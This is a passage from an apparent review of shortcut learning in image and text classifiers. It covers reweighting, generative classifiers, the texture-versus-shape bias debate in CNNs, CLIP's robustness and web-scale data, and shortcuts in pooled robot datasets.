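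This seems to contradict the CelebA results, where weight decay helped, but the models differ in whether they can memorise their training data. Bombari and Mondelli's unpenalised model has too few weights to fit the noise in its data, so it has to learn roughly the right rule. A large image classifier without a penalty can memorise its minority examples, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this may do more good than harm.

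Memorisation also explains why model size can matter. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA, with extra weight on the minority groups. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on the test set. The widest ones fitted every training picture and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training pictures did better than 42.4%.

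A small model can't fit every example, so extra weight on the minority groups forces it to find a rule that works for them. A large model can fit those groups by memorising their examples. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every model size, so shrinking the network is not a remedy by itself. The weighting again requires shortcut labels. Large models did well when Sagawa and colleagues deleted majority examples instead. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small one trained on all of it with the extra weight.

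### Modelling the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of a picture given a label. To classify a new picture, the generative classifier computes how probable the picture is under each label, multiplies that by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest product.

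Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built image classifiers this way from diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. They added noise to a picture, had the model predict the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they put each label's marker in turn before a comment and calculated the probability of the comment's words given that marker.

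A generative classifier should be less prone to gradient starvation, because the background alone doesn't determine what the rest of the picture looks like. Li and colleagues measured the gradients on CivilComments. The ordinary classifier's gradients on majority examples quickly shrank to almost nothing, while the generative classifier's stayed about as large as its gradients on minority examples.

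The researchers trained every model from scratch and used no shortcut labels, even to choose settings. They also ran tests on satellite images and on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training set. The last column shows results for an ordinary classifier trained with the classes balanced.

| Dataset and measure | Standard training | Generative classifier | Classes balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
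| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 79.4% | 31.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| Satellite images, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% | 78.3% |

The generative classifier did best on all five, but on CelebA almost all of the gain came from balancing the classes. The improvement was by far the largest on Waterbirds, where the generative classifier was also more accurate on data like the training set (96.8% against 88.8%). Its worst-group accuracy there was about what the trend among ordinary classifiers would predict for such an accurate model, so it may have learned more from the pictures without being especially resistant to the background.

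The image models also had far more parameters than the ordinary classifiers, although making the ordinary ones larger didn't help. The text comparison best isolates the training objective because both kinds of model had the same architecture and size. Learning p(x | y) instead of p(y | x) raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 35.7% to 61.4%, but lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%, a large loss for a comment filter.

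Li and colleagues studied a simple case to see when the generative approach works. They compared logistic regression, which learns p(y | x), with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. In their data, the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the shortcut indicates the correct class in 90% of examples. When the features are independent within each class, discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class.

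If the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15, it typically contributes 2/0.15², or about 89, to the output. The shortcut contributes only about 4.4, and amplifying it makes no difference because its variance grows too. But if the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, its contribution drops to about 5.6, and the two nearly cancel on a minority example. In the experiments with that noisier core feature, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples. The generative approach therefore favours whichever feature is most consistent within a class, which helps only if that is the core feature. Li and colleagues also say that the image classifiers currently take too much computation to run in practice.

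### A rival in tuned standard training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, gave good reason to be wary of large gains reported for new training methods. Domain generalisation means training on data from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and testing on a source not used in training. Researchers had proposed many methods that use the differences between sources to find features that hold in all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these with standard training on seven image datasets, giving each method the same network, data and number of tuning attempts. They trained 45,900 networks for the comparison.

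| How they chose the settings | Standard training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Validation pictures from the training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Leaving out one training source at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Pictures from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat standard training by more than one point on average. Carefully tuned standard training outperformed the best previously published results on the four datasets checked.

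Results on a dataset of coloured digits, in which the relationship between colour and label changes from source to source, differed from the averages. Invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to learn features for which the same last layer is best on every source, scored 51.8% when the researchers chose its settings on the training sources, against 52.0% for standard training. When they chose the settings on the test source, it scored 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. The method therefore outperformed standard training only when its settings were chosen using data in which the shortcut had changed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

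The comparison doesn't show that the learner is unimportant. Some of the datasets test whether a network can recognise cartoons or sketches after training on other kinds of picture, which is a different problem from ignoring a shortcut. Standard training also benefited from the researchers randomly cropping, recolouring and flipping most of the training pictures. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, and choosing the right changes takes some knowledge of which features don't matter. A poor choice can lower accuracy, as it did when Izmailov and colleagues erased random blocks of the Waterbirds pictures. Worst-group accuracy fell even after last-layer retraining, probably because a block could hide a whole bird but not a whole background.

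More recent comparisons also give mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds for Just Train Twice, with settings chosen using shortcut labels. When Li and colleagues trained it from scratch and without those labels, it scored 32.9%, against 32.2% for standard training. In their tests on CelebA, it did worse than standard training, as Puli and colleagues had also found.

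### Learning without being told about the shortcut

Margin control and generative classifiers are the clearest cases in which changing how a model learns improved results without shortcut labels. Last-layer retraining on a balanced sample achieved worst-group accuracy of around 90% on Waterbirds and CelebA, and neither method reached that level, although differences in pre-training and tuning make the comparison rough.

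Margin control and generative classifiers also replace shortcut labels with an assumption about which feature is the core one. Margin control assumes that the core feature fits every example equally well, while the shortcut fails on some. Generative classifiers work best if the core feature varies little within a class. Just Train Twice and similar methods assume that a network learns the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues showed that such methods can fail completely when a network learns both features at the same time, as it did with their staircase features.

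If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, nothing in the pictures would indicate whether the bird or the background was the core feature. A network could give every picture the same margin using only the background, and the first network in Just Train Twice might make no mistakes for the second to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues' network could recognise birds even after training on such a set. To make a network rely on that ability, someone still has to supply pictures of birds on the wrong background or specify that the background doesn't count.

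## Whether image classifiers' use of texture comes from the data or the networks

In most photographs of a cat, a network could recognize the animal by the texture of its fur or by its outline, so a correct answer doesn't show which cue it used. To find out, researchers have to separate the two cues, and they disagree about how. They have also given three different explanations for networks' use of texture: the photographs in ImageNet, the way people train networks on them, and the convolutional architecture.

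### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test of texture bias in convolutional neural networks (CNNs) comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette filled with cracked grey elephant skin and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always identified the pictures by shape, while four networks tended to classify them by texture.

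The test contains 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, made from 160 sources of shape and 48 of texture. A network's texture preference is n_t/(n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of its answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a texture preference of 0.77 on this test for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

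Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. In the cue-conflict test, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures relied much more on shape than one trained on the original photographs. Since the architecture was the same, the researchers attributed the preference for texture to ImageNet.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) attributed some of the networks' use of texture to the training procedure. According to a summary by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, altering the images during training, for example by blurring them, increased the use of shape more than changing the architecture did. Developers usually count such alterations, called augmentation, as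 part of training. But repainting every photograph is also augmentation, so the same kind of change can be taken as evidence that the use of texture comes from the data or that it comes from the training.

### Damaging one cue at a time

As their title suggests, Burgert and colleagues reject the finding that everyone else was trying to explain. They have three criticisms of the 2019 test:

- The "texture" in the pictures included colour and pieces of contour. (It is hard to say what the texture of a chair would be without any of its parts.)
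- The texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all over a picture, so the texture had an advantage that had nothing to do with the networks' preferences.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouette of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own test has no conflicting cues. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and damaged one cue at a time. Cutting a photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts its global shape, or overall arrangement. A 6×6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduces texture, and converting the photograph to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of names instead of icons.

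These figures are each viewer's accuracy on damaged pictures as a share of their accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
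| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that this reliance is not built into the architecture. Their evidence for the second conclusion is that modern training raised the same ResNet-50's score from 28% to 62%. This is good evidence that training matters, but modern training often includes blanking out parts of pictures. A network used to this may cope better with shuffled squares without having learned anything more about shape.

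The comparison between 80% and 28% is less convincing, because the two alterations were not equally severe. The researchers found that the smoothing filter kept about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle kept only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration removes one cue completely while leaving the others intact.

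Damaging a cue also doesn't show which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. If the fur and the outline are each enough to identify a cat, a network can still identify it without the fur, yet the same network might follow the fur whenever the two disagree. This could be true here, because most of the 800 photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and such pictures probably contain several good cues. Similarly, people kept 97% of their accuracy when the 3×3 shuffle destroyed the outline, but that doesn't mean outlines are unimportant to them.

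A second experiment shows the influence of the data more clearly. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks separately on ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images. The networks trained on ordinary photographs depended most on local shape, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour and those trained on satellite images more on texture. The architecture and basic training procedure were the same, so the data must have made the difference. But texture isn't obviously a shortcut in a satellite image, where it may be the best way to tell a field from a residential area.

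### Cleaner outlines and textures

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the 2019 pictures. The participants identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People in the original test may therefore have strongly favored shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

Convolutional networks also had trouble with the pictures. When they could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. Limiting them to the test's own categories raised these averages to 20% and 30%. This change lowered the apparent preference for texture, calculated from the averages as texture's share of the shape and texture answers, from 84% to 60%.

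The ratio also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues found an example when they stored the weights of trained networks with fewer and fewer bits, which makes networks less accurate. The networks seemed to rely increasingly on shape in the 2019 test, but when the cues were cleaner, they got worse at using both shape and texture.

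To make those cleaner cues, the researchers chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by surface, such as strawberries. The shape pictures show white contours on black, and the texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. A network's score on each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so a second choice scores 1/2. Texture preference is the average score on texture pictures divided by the sum of the average scores on texture and shape pictures. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old test.

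These two numbers measure different things. In the new test, each picture contains only one cue, so 0.49 means ResNet-50 ranks the right label about equally well from clean contours and from clean textures. It doesn't show how the network would label a picture that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Kim and colleagues also chose categories with distinctive cues of each kind, so some of the balance comes from the test's design. The result again depends on the scoring. When only first choices were counted, convolutional networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture, which would be a texture preference of 58%.

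Kim and colleagues accept Burgert and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 doesn't rely strongly on texture, but not their method. They object that the method doesn't fully account for fine-grained texture and still depends on a ratio. They also tried both the old test and the new one on ResNet-50s trained in ways meant to encourage the use of shape, such as on repainted pictures, and only the new test showed the expected shift towards shape. This is a reasonable check only if such training makes networks use shape more, which is part of what the tests are meant to measure.

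### Where people still do better

In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) made pictures with conflicting shapes and textures without using style transfer. They took 100 digital models of objects such as elephants, mugs and telephones, viewed each from 12 angles, and gave it textures from real photographs. One version was a flat silhouette filled with the texture, and the other added shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other.

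Five networks named the shape in 35% of the flat pictures and the texture in 27%. With shading, the figures were 46% and 19%. Only one network, a transformer called Swin, named the texture more often than the shape, and only in flat pictures. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 44% on flat pictures, far below the 77% from the 2019 test. This may be partly because the background was plain black, so the texture no longer covered the whole picture. But the objects and textures also differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the background caused the earlier result.

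People still did much better, getting 87% of the flat pictures and 92% of the shaded ones right when Cutler and colleagues asked them for the shape. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody can tell a standard classifier which cue to report. But even if every texture answer counted as correct, the networks would have scored only about 61% on the flat pictures.

Cutler and colleagues also infer from their results that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when they saw an object from an unusual angle, but didn't help from a typical one. It raised the networks' accuracy by 12 percentage points from typical angles and 8 from unusual ones. The researchers' interpretation may be right, but people already scored 95% on typical views without shading, so they had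 little room to improve.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a larger comparison in *iScience*. According to the news agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some filled the picture with many small copies of the object. Whenever the silhouette was the only clue, the networks did worse than people.

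The researchers then filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People had no difficulty, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "window screen". "Chain mail" describes the surface fairly well, so whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the picture is supposed to show. But the networks also did worse than people on the plain silhouettes, which had no misleading surface.

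Networks trained on both pictures and text were generally more like people, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be used alone. This seems to conflict with Burgert and colleagues' finding that CLIP matched people almost exactly. The explanation may be that a network can be good at recognising shuffled photographs, which lack the overall shape, and still be poor at recognising silhouettes, which contain nothing else.

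Other tests point to the same weakness. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that these networks can encode short stretches of edge and how they relate, but not how they fit together into a whole. It found that texture was about as strong a cue as shape, which is closer to the newer estimates than to 0.77. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and over a thousand models on objects with fragmented outlines. People remained highly accurate, while most models performed near chance.

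### Networks that can learn shape but use colour

Photographs make it hard to say why networks neglect shape, because nobody can define the shape of a cat precisely. In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) therefore used drawings of simple objects. In one dataset, the two classes were horizontal and vertical rectangles. Rectangles in one class were red or blue, and those in the other were green or magenta, so either orientation or colour was enough to identify the class. Other datasets used L and T shapes, or stripes instead of colours.

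Jarvers and Neumann found that four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and two transformers, learned colour or stripes and ignored shape. When they swapped the colours between the classes, accuracy fell to nearly zero. This matches what Scimeca and colleagues found with colour and shape, but Jarvers and Neumann also asked whether the networks could have learned the shapes at all.

When the same architectures were trained on plain grey shapes, a small convolutional network learned to classify both the rectangles and the letters almost perfectly. This network could learn shape, so ignoring it when colour was available had been a shortcut. ResNet-50 reached 75.5% on the rectangles but failed to learn the letters, and the transformers learned neither. Transformers pretrained on ImageNet, however, could learn both tasks. Pretraining on ImageNet, which people had blamed for teaching networks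 to use texture, had apparently given these transformers features they needed to recognise shape.

Jarvers and Neumann attribute the small network's behaviour to the way gradient descent averages over pictures. If a unit responds weakly to red, every red rectangle strengthens that response, because all red rectangles belong to the same class, and the changes add up. For a unit that responds to vertical edges, the changes are less consistent. Rectangles of every class have two vertical edges, and the change each picture produces depends on the rectangle's colour and the brightness of the background. Averaged over many pictures, these changes partly cancel. This is one way colour could become more available than shape.

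To check this, the researchers looked for groups of pictures that would push a network's weights in similar directions. These groups largely matched the classes in networks trained only on colour but not in networks trained only on shape, and networks trained only on stripes fell in between.

Jarvers and Neumann then changed the architecture so that strong responses suppressed weaker ones nearby. Fewer units were active for each picture, which broke up the groups of similar updates. Trained on coloured rectangles, this network classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly. When colour and orientation conflicted, it followed orientation 68.6% of the time. The training pictures were the same and the network still learned by gradient descent, so the difference came from the architecture. With stripes, though, the network showed no clear preference for shape, and they warn that the same explanation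 may not apply to natural photographs.

### New architectures and new kinds of experience

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, takes the architectural explanation furthest. He argues that the preference for texture comes from the inductive biases of convolutional networks that pass information only forwards, and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. The competing units support his argument, but the ResNet-50's improvement from 28% to 62% counts against it, because only the network's training had changed.

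*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) shows that a simple architectural change can have drawbacks. Convolutional networks contain pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Sawada and colleagues spaced out the positions that each neighbourhood covers so that the network would combine information from a wider area. They trained only a new last layer and left the other weights unchanged.

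Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and by 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 0.9 on sketches and by 12.8 on dog breeds. Some of the losses may have occurred because the filters received inputs they had not been trained on. But a network trained on ImageNet with widely spaced filters from the start also lost accuracy on dog breeds, by 26.5 points, while gaining 3.1 on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes. Neither experiment used conflicting cues, so the gains don't show which cue the altered networks would follow.

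The dog breeds are also among ImageNet's labels. Cutler and colleagues point out that a network trained on ImageNet has to tell a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier as well as a stingray from a hen. For the terriers, the coat is a core feature. A designer who wants a network to recognise breeds has no reason to discourage it from using texture. If the designer then objects when the same network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, they are asking it to do a task that the labels didn't define.

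Another possibility is that networks need visual experience more like people's. Babies' vision is blurry at first, which hides fine texture, so researchers have trained networks on blurred pictures. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, this lowered ResNet-50's texture preference only from 44% to 41% on flat pictures, and from 31% to 30% on shaded ones. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with training that imitates the development of human vision.

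People also see objects from many sides as they move around. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks trained on similar sequences of views, along with information about the observer's movement. Without further training, the networks matched the accuracy of 350 people at judging which of several pictures showed a different object. Standard vision models did considerably worse. This suggests that still photographs lack something useful for learning three-dimensional shape. The task requires comparing objects rather than naming them, so the result doesn't show that these networks would recognise a cat from its silhouette.

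People's advantage is unlikely to come from having more experience. Temple University (2025) describes a study in which children aged three to five recognised briefly shown objects better than the best available vision models, except those with more visual experience than a person could ever have. So the children had either a more useful kind of experience or a visual system that learned more from it, and we can't tell which by comparing them with networks.

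### What the measurements do to the causal claim

The original argument for blaming ImageNet was that ResNet-50 strongly preferred texture and that repainting the training pictures reversed this preference. Both findings depend on the test. In newer measurements, the original texture preference falls from 0.77 to somewhere near one half. The evidence for the reversal is also weakened because style transfer produced both the new training pictures and the test pictures, so the network may just have become better at handling repainted photographs.

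Cutler and colleagues' pictures avoid that overlap. On these pictures, adding repainted photographs to the training lowered ResNet-50's texture preference from 44% to 42% without shading and from 31% to 28% with it. Kim and colleagues, using cleaner cues, found a statistically significant shift towards shape in three networks whose training emphasised shape, including training on repainted pictures. Changing the data therefore probably has a real effect, but the 2019 test is a poor measure of its size.

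A flawed test can still give useful comparisons if researchers hold everything else constant and the flaw affects both sides equally. Such comparisons suggest that the training method, the images and the network's design all play a part. Different training changed how well the same ResNet-50 handled shuffled photographs, and the kind of image changed which cues it depended on. Competition between units let a small network learn shape from pictures from which other networks had learned only colour.

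In the newer tests, networks' difficulty with whole outlines is more puzzling than their moderate use of texture, which is not very surprising given that they have to recognise dog breeds. Making texture useless during training doesn't seem to fix this difficulty. Jarvers and Neumann cite earlier work in which networks trained on repainted pictures preferred shape in cue-conflict tests but still seemed unable to process an object's global shape. Those networks may have learned to use local contours instead. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues for networks that combine local texture with the overall arrangement of parts, rather than relying on only one.

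Researchers could test whether data or architecture causes the difficulty with outlines by training one architecture twice, once on still photographs and once on sequences of views, and comparing how well the two versions classify silhouettes. They could then repeat the experiment with an architecture designed to combine distant parts of a picture. If training on sequences helped both architectures equally, that would favour the data explanation. If it helped only the second, the improvement would depend on both the data and the architecture.

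## Whether large and varied training data removes shortcuts

Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. A collection of several hundred million pictures from the web shows birds in nearly every setting. If shortcuts come from narrow datasets, models trained on such collections should learn far fewer shortcuts.

### Why CLIP coped with unfamiliar pictures

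CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training with a contrastive loss makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and chooses the closest, with no further training.

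Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set built to resemble the original ImageNet test set, while CLIP loses 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's smaller drop: the number of training images, the mix of images, the captions, the phrases used at test time and the contrastive loss.

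They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy. If a model improves on the new test only as much as its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts, its effective robustness is zero.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether CLIP's robustness comes from its captions or its loss. The study collected the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the pictures and this text with CLIP's loss and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both networks followed roughly the same trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness.

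They then kept a varied set of pictures but removed nearly all the language. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions and trained it further on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection with full captions. Both had higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

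Changing the test phrases did not improve effective robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet pictures with contrastive losses. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the explanation. The remaining explanation was the mix of pictures in the training data.

The first experiment is the weak point, because the network trained on Flickr text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. At such low accuracy, a real difference in robustness would be hard to see. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a better-matched comparison by training CLIP and DINO, which learns from pictures alone, on the same 10 million pictures with the same architecture. With a new last layer, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2,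 while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%.

The training method still affected what the networks learned. CLIP was 20.6 points better than DINO at telling car models apart, and its features grouped pictures by the kind of object, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. Networks with equal robustness scores can therefore have learned different features, and ImageNetV2 was not designed to test cases where an object and its background conflict.

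### What "varied" has to include

Fang and colleagues didn't establish what about the mix of pictures helped. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that web collections already contain the kinds of picture used in the tests (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). CLIP was known for recognising objects in drawings and paintings, where networks trained on photographs had failed. The researchers trained a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions and ran it on 200 million pictures from LAION, a public web collection. At least 7.9%, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

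When trained on 57 million pictures that a classifier had identified as photographs, CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of its apparent ability to generalise had come from training on the same kind of picture as the test. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also used controlled training sets, and found that CLIP had to train on several kinds of picture before it could generalise to a new kind.

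This still helps anyone who wants a model that recognises drawings. But it means that web-scale data works much like counterexamples added to a small dataset, in that both protect a model against the changes they happen to include.

### Polar bears on grass

Images from the web have their own regularities, which tests designed around ImageNet may miss. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal to look for them in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and tested one CLIP model on the photographs. For each of 45 animals, they kept the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

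Other CLIP models also did worse on the second group. ViT-B/16 and ViT-bigG/14 are a small and a very large vision transformer, and DFN-2B is a web collection that a trained filter has cleaned:

| Network | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
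| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

In the last row, a network trained on about a million labelled photographs surprisingly lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same size trained on billions.

But the comparison favours the ImageNet network, because the researchers chose the backgrounds by looking for cases where a CLIP model failed. If they had looked for an ImageNet network's failures instead, CLIP might well have looked better. The test shows that several CLIP models share the same weaknesses, but it can't show which kind of training produces fewer shortcuts overall.

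It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked CLIP's access to one region of each picture at a time to see which regions its answer depended on. Their CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. They attributed only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors to the background, or 2.0% of all the easy pictures and 3.4% of all the hard ones, so backgrounds would explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

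That estimate is probably too low. A background can tip a close decision between two kinds of cat even when the model depends mostly on the cat. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image generator to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 new kinds of background, accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though the generator may also have made the objects harder to recognise. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tests the effect of the background more directly. For two CLIP models trained on filtered data, the CounterAnimal gap stayed at about 10 and 6 points after the researchers masked the background, so the animals in the hard photographs must be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose.

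Wang and colleagues also tested the loss separately by training CLIP further on pictures they made of nine kinds of object, in which the background colour matched the class 80% of the time. CLIP's contrastive loss gave no clear advantage over ordinary classification when the colours changed, even when the captions named the background colour. This agrees with Fang and colleagues that the contrastive loss offers no special protection.

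### Larger models and cleaner data

Wang and colleagues found smaller drops in larger models and in models trained on filtered data, but little benefit from more data of the same kind. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, came to a different conclusion about size. They tested 194 public models, most of them versions of CLIP or close relatives. Besides ImageNet and CelebA they used UrbanCars, a set of collages in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car. These are rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

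| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one series of four models, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% from smallest to largest. Size is therefore better described as having no reliable effect than as harmful.

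Model size correlated with performance much more strongly when the background and the other object both agreed with the car (0.52) than when both disagreed (0.16). The extra capacity seems to have helped larger models use the context as well as recognise the car. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on a different set of misleading pictures and found that larger versions did consistently better, so the effect of size depends on the shortcut.

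The correlation with the amount of data also needs careful interpretation, because some of the 194 models can barely recognise anything. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered pictures averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars. Among the large collections, more data barely helps. The UrbanCars average rose from 60.3% with LAION-400M to 62.2% with LAION-2B, but in another collection it fell from 62.0% with 1 billion unfiltered pictures to 60.8% with 12.8 billion. This fits what Wang and colleagues found.

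Sarridis and colleagues also credit filtering with a gain of up to 25 points. Models trained on a filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. But the two groups contain different networks. A closer comparison uses a billion unfiltered pictures and a filtered set of similar size from the same source. Filtering raised average ImageNet accuracy from 54.0% to 77.3% and CelebA worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 81.1%, but UrbanCars accuracy stayed at 62.0%. A filter that keeps pictures matching their captions is not designed to break the link between pickup trucks and the countryside.

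### Large collections made of narrow parts

Robotics researchers build large training sets by pooling recordings from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts in the resulting robot controllers to a lack of variety within each part of the pooled data and large differences between the parts.

Suppose one laboratory always films from the left while its robot picks up cups, and another always films from the right while its robot opens drawers. The camera angle never changes within either set of recordings, so neither contains a misleading correlation. Once the sets are combined, the angle predicts the task perfectly, and a controller can choose the task without using the spoken or written instruction. Similarly, in the pooled chest X-rays, the hospital predicted the disease only after researchers combined data from different hospitals. Adding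 a third laboratory with its own fixed camera would make the collection larger and more varied without weakening the shortcut, but filming each task from several angles would weaken it.

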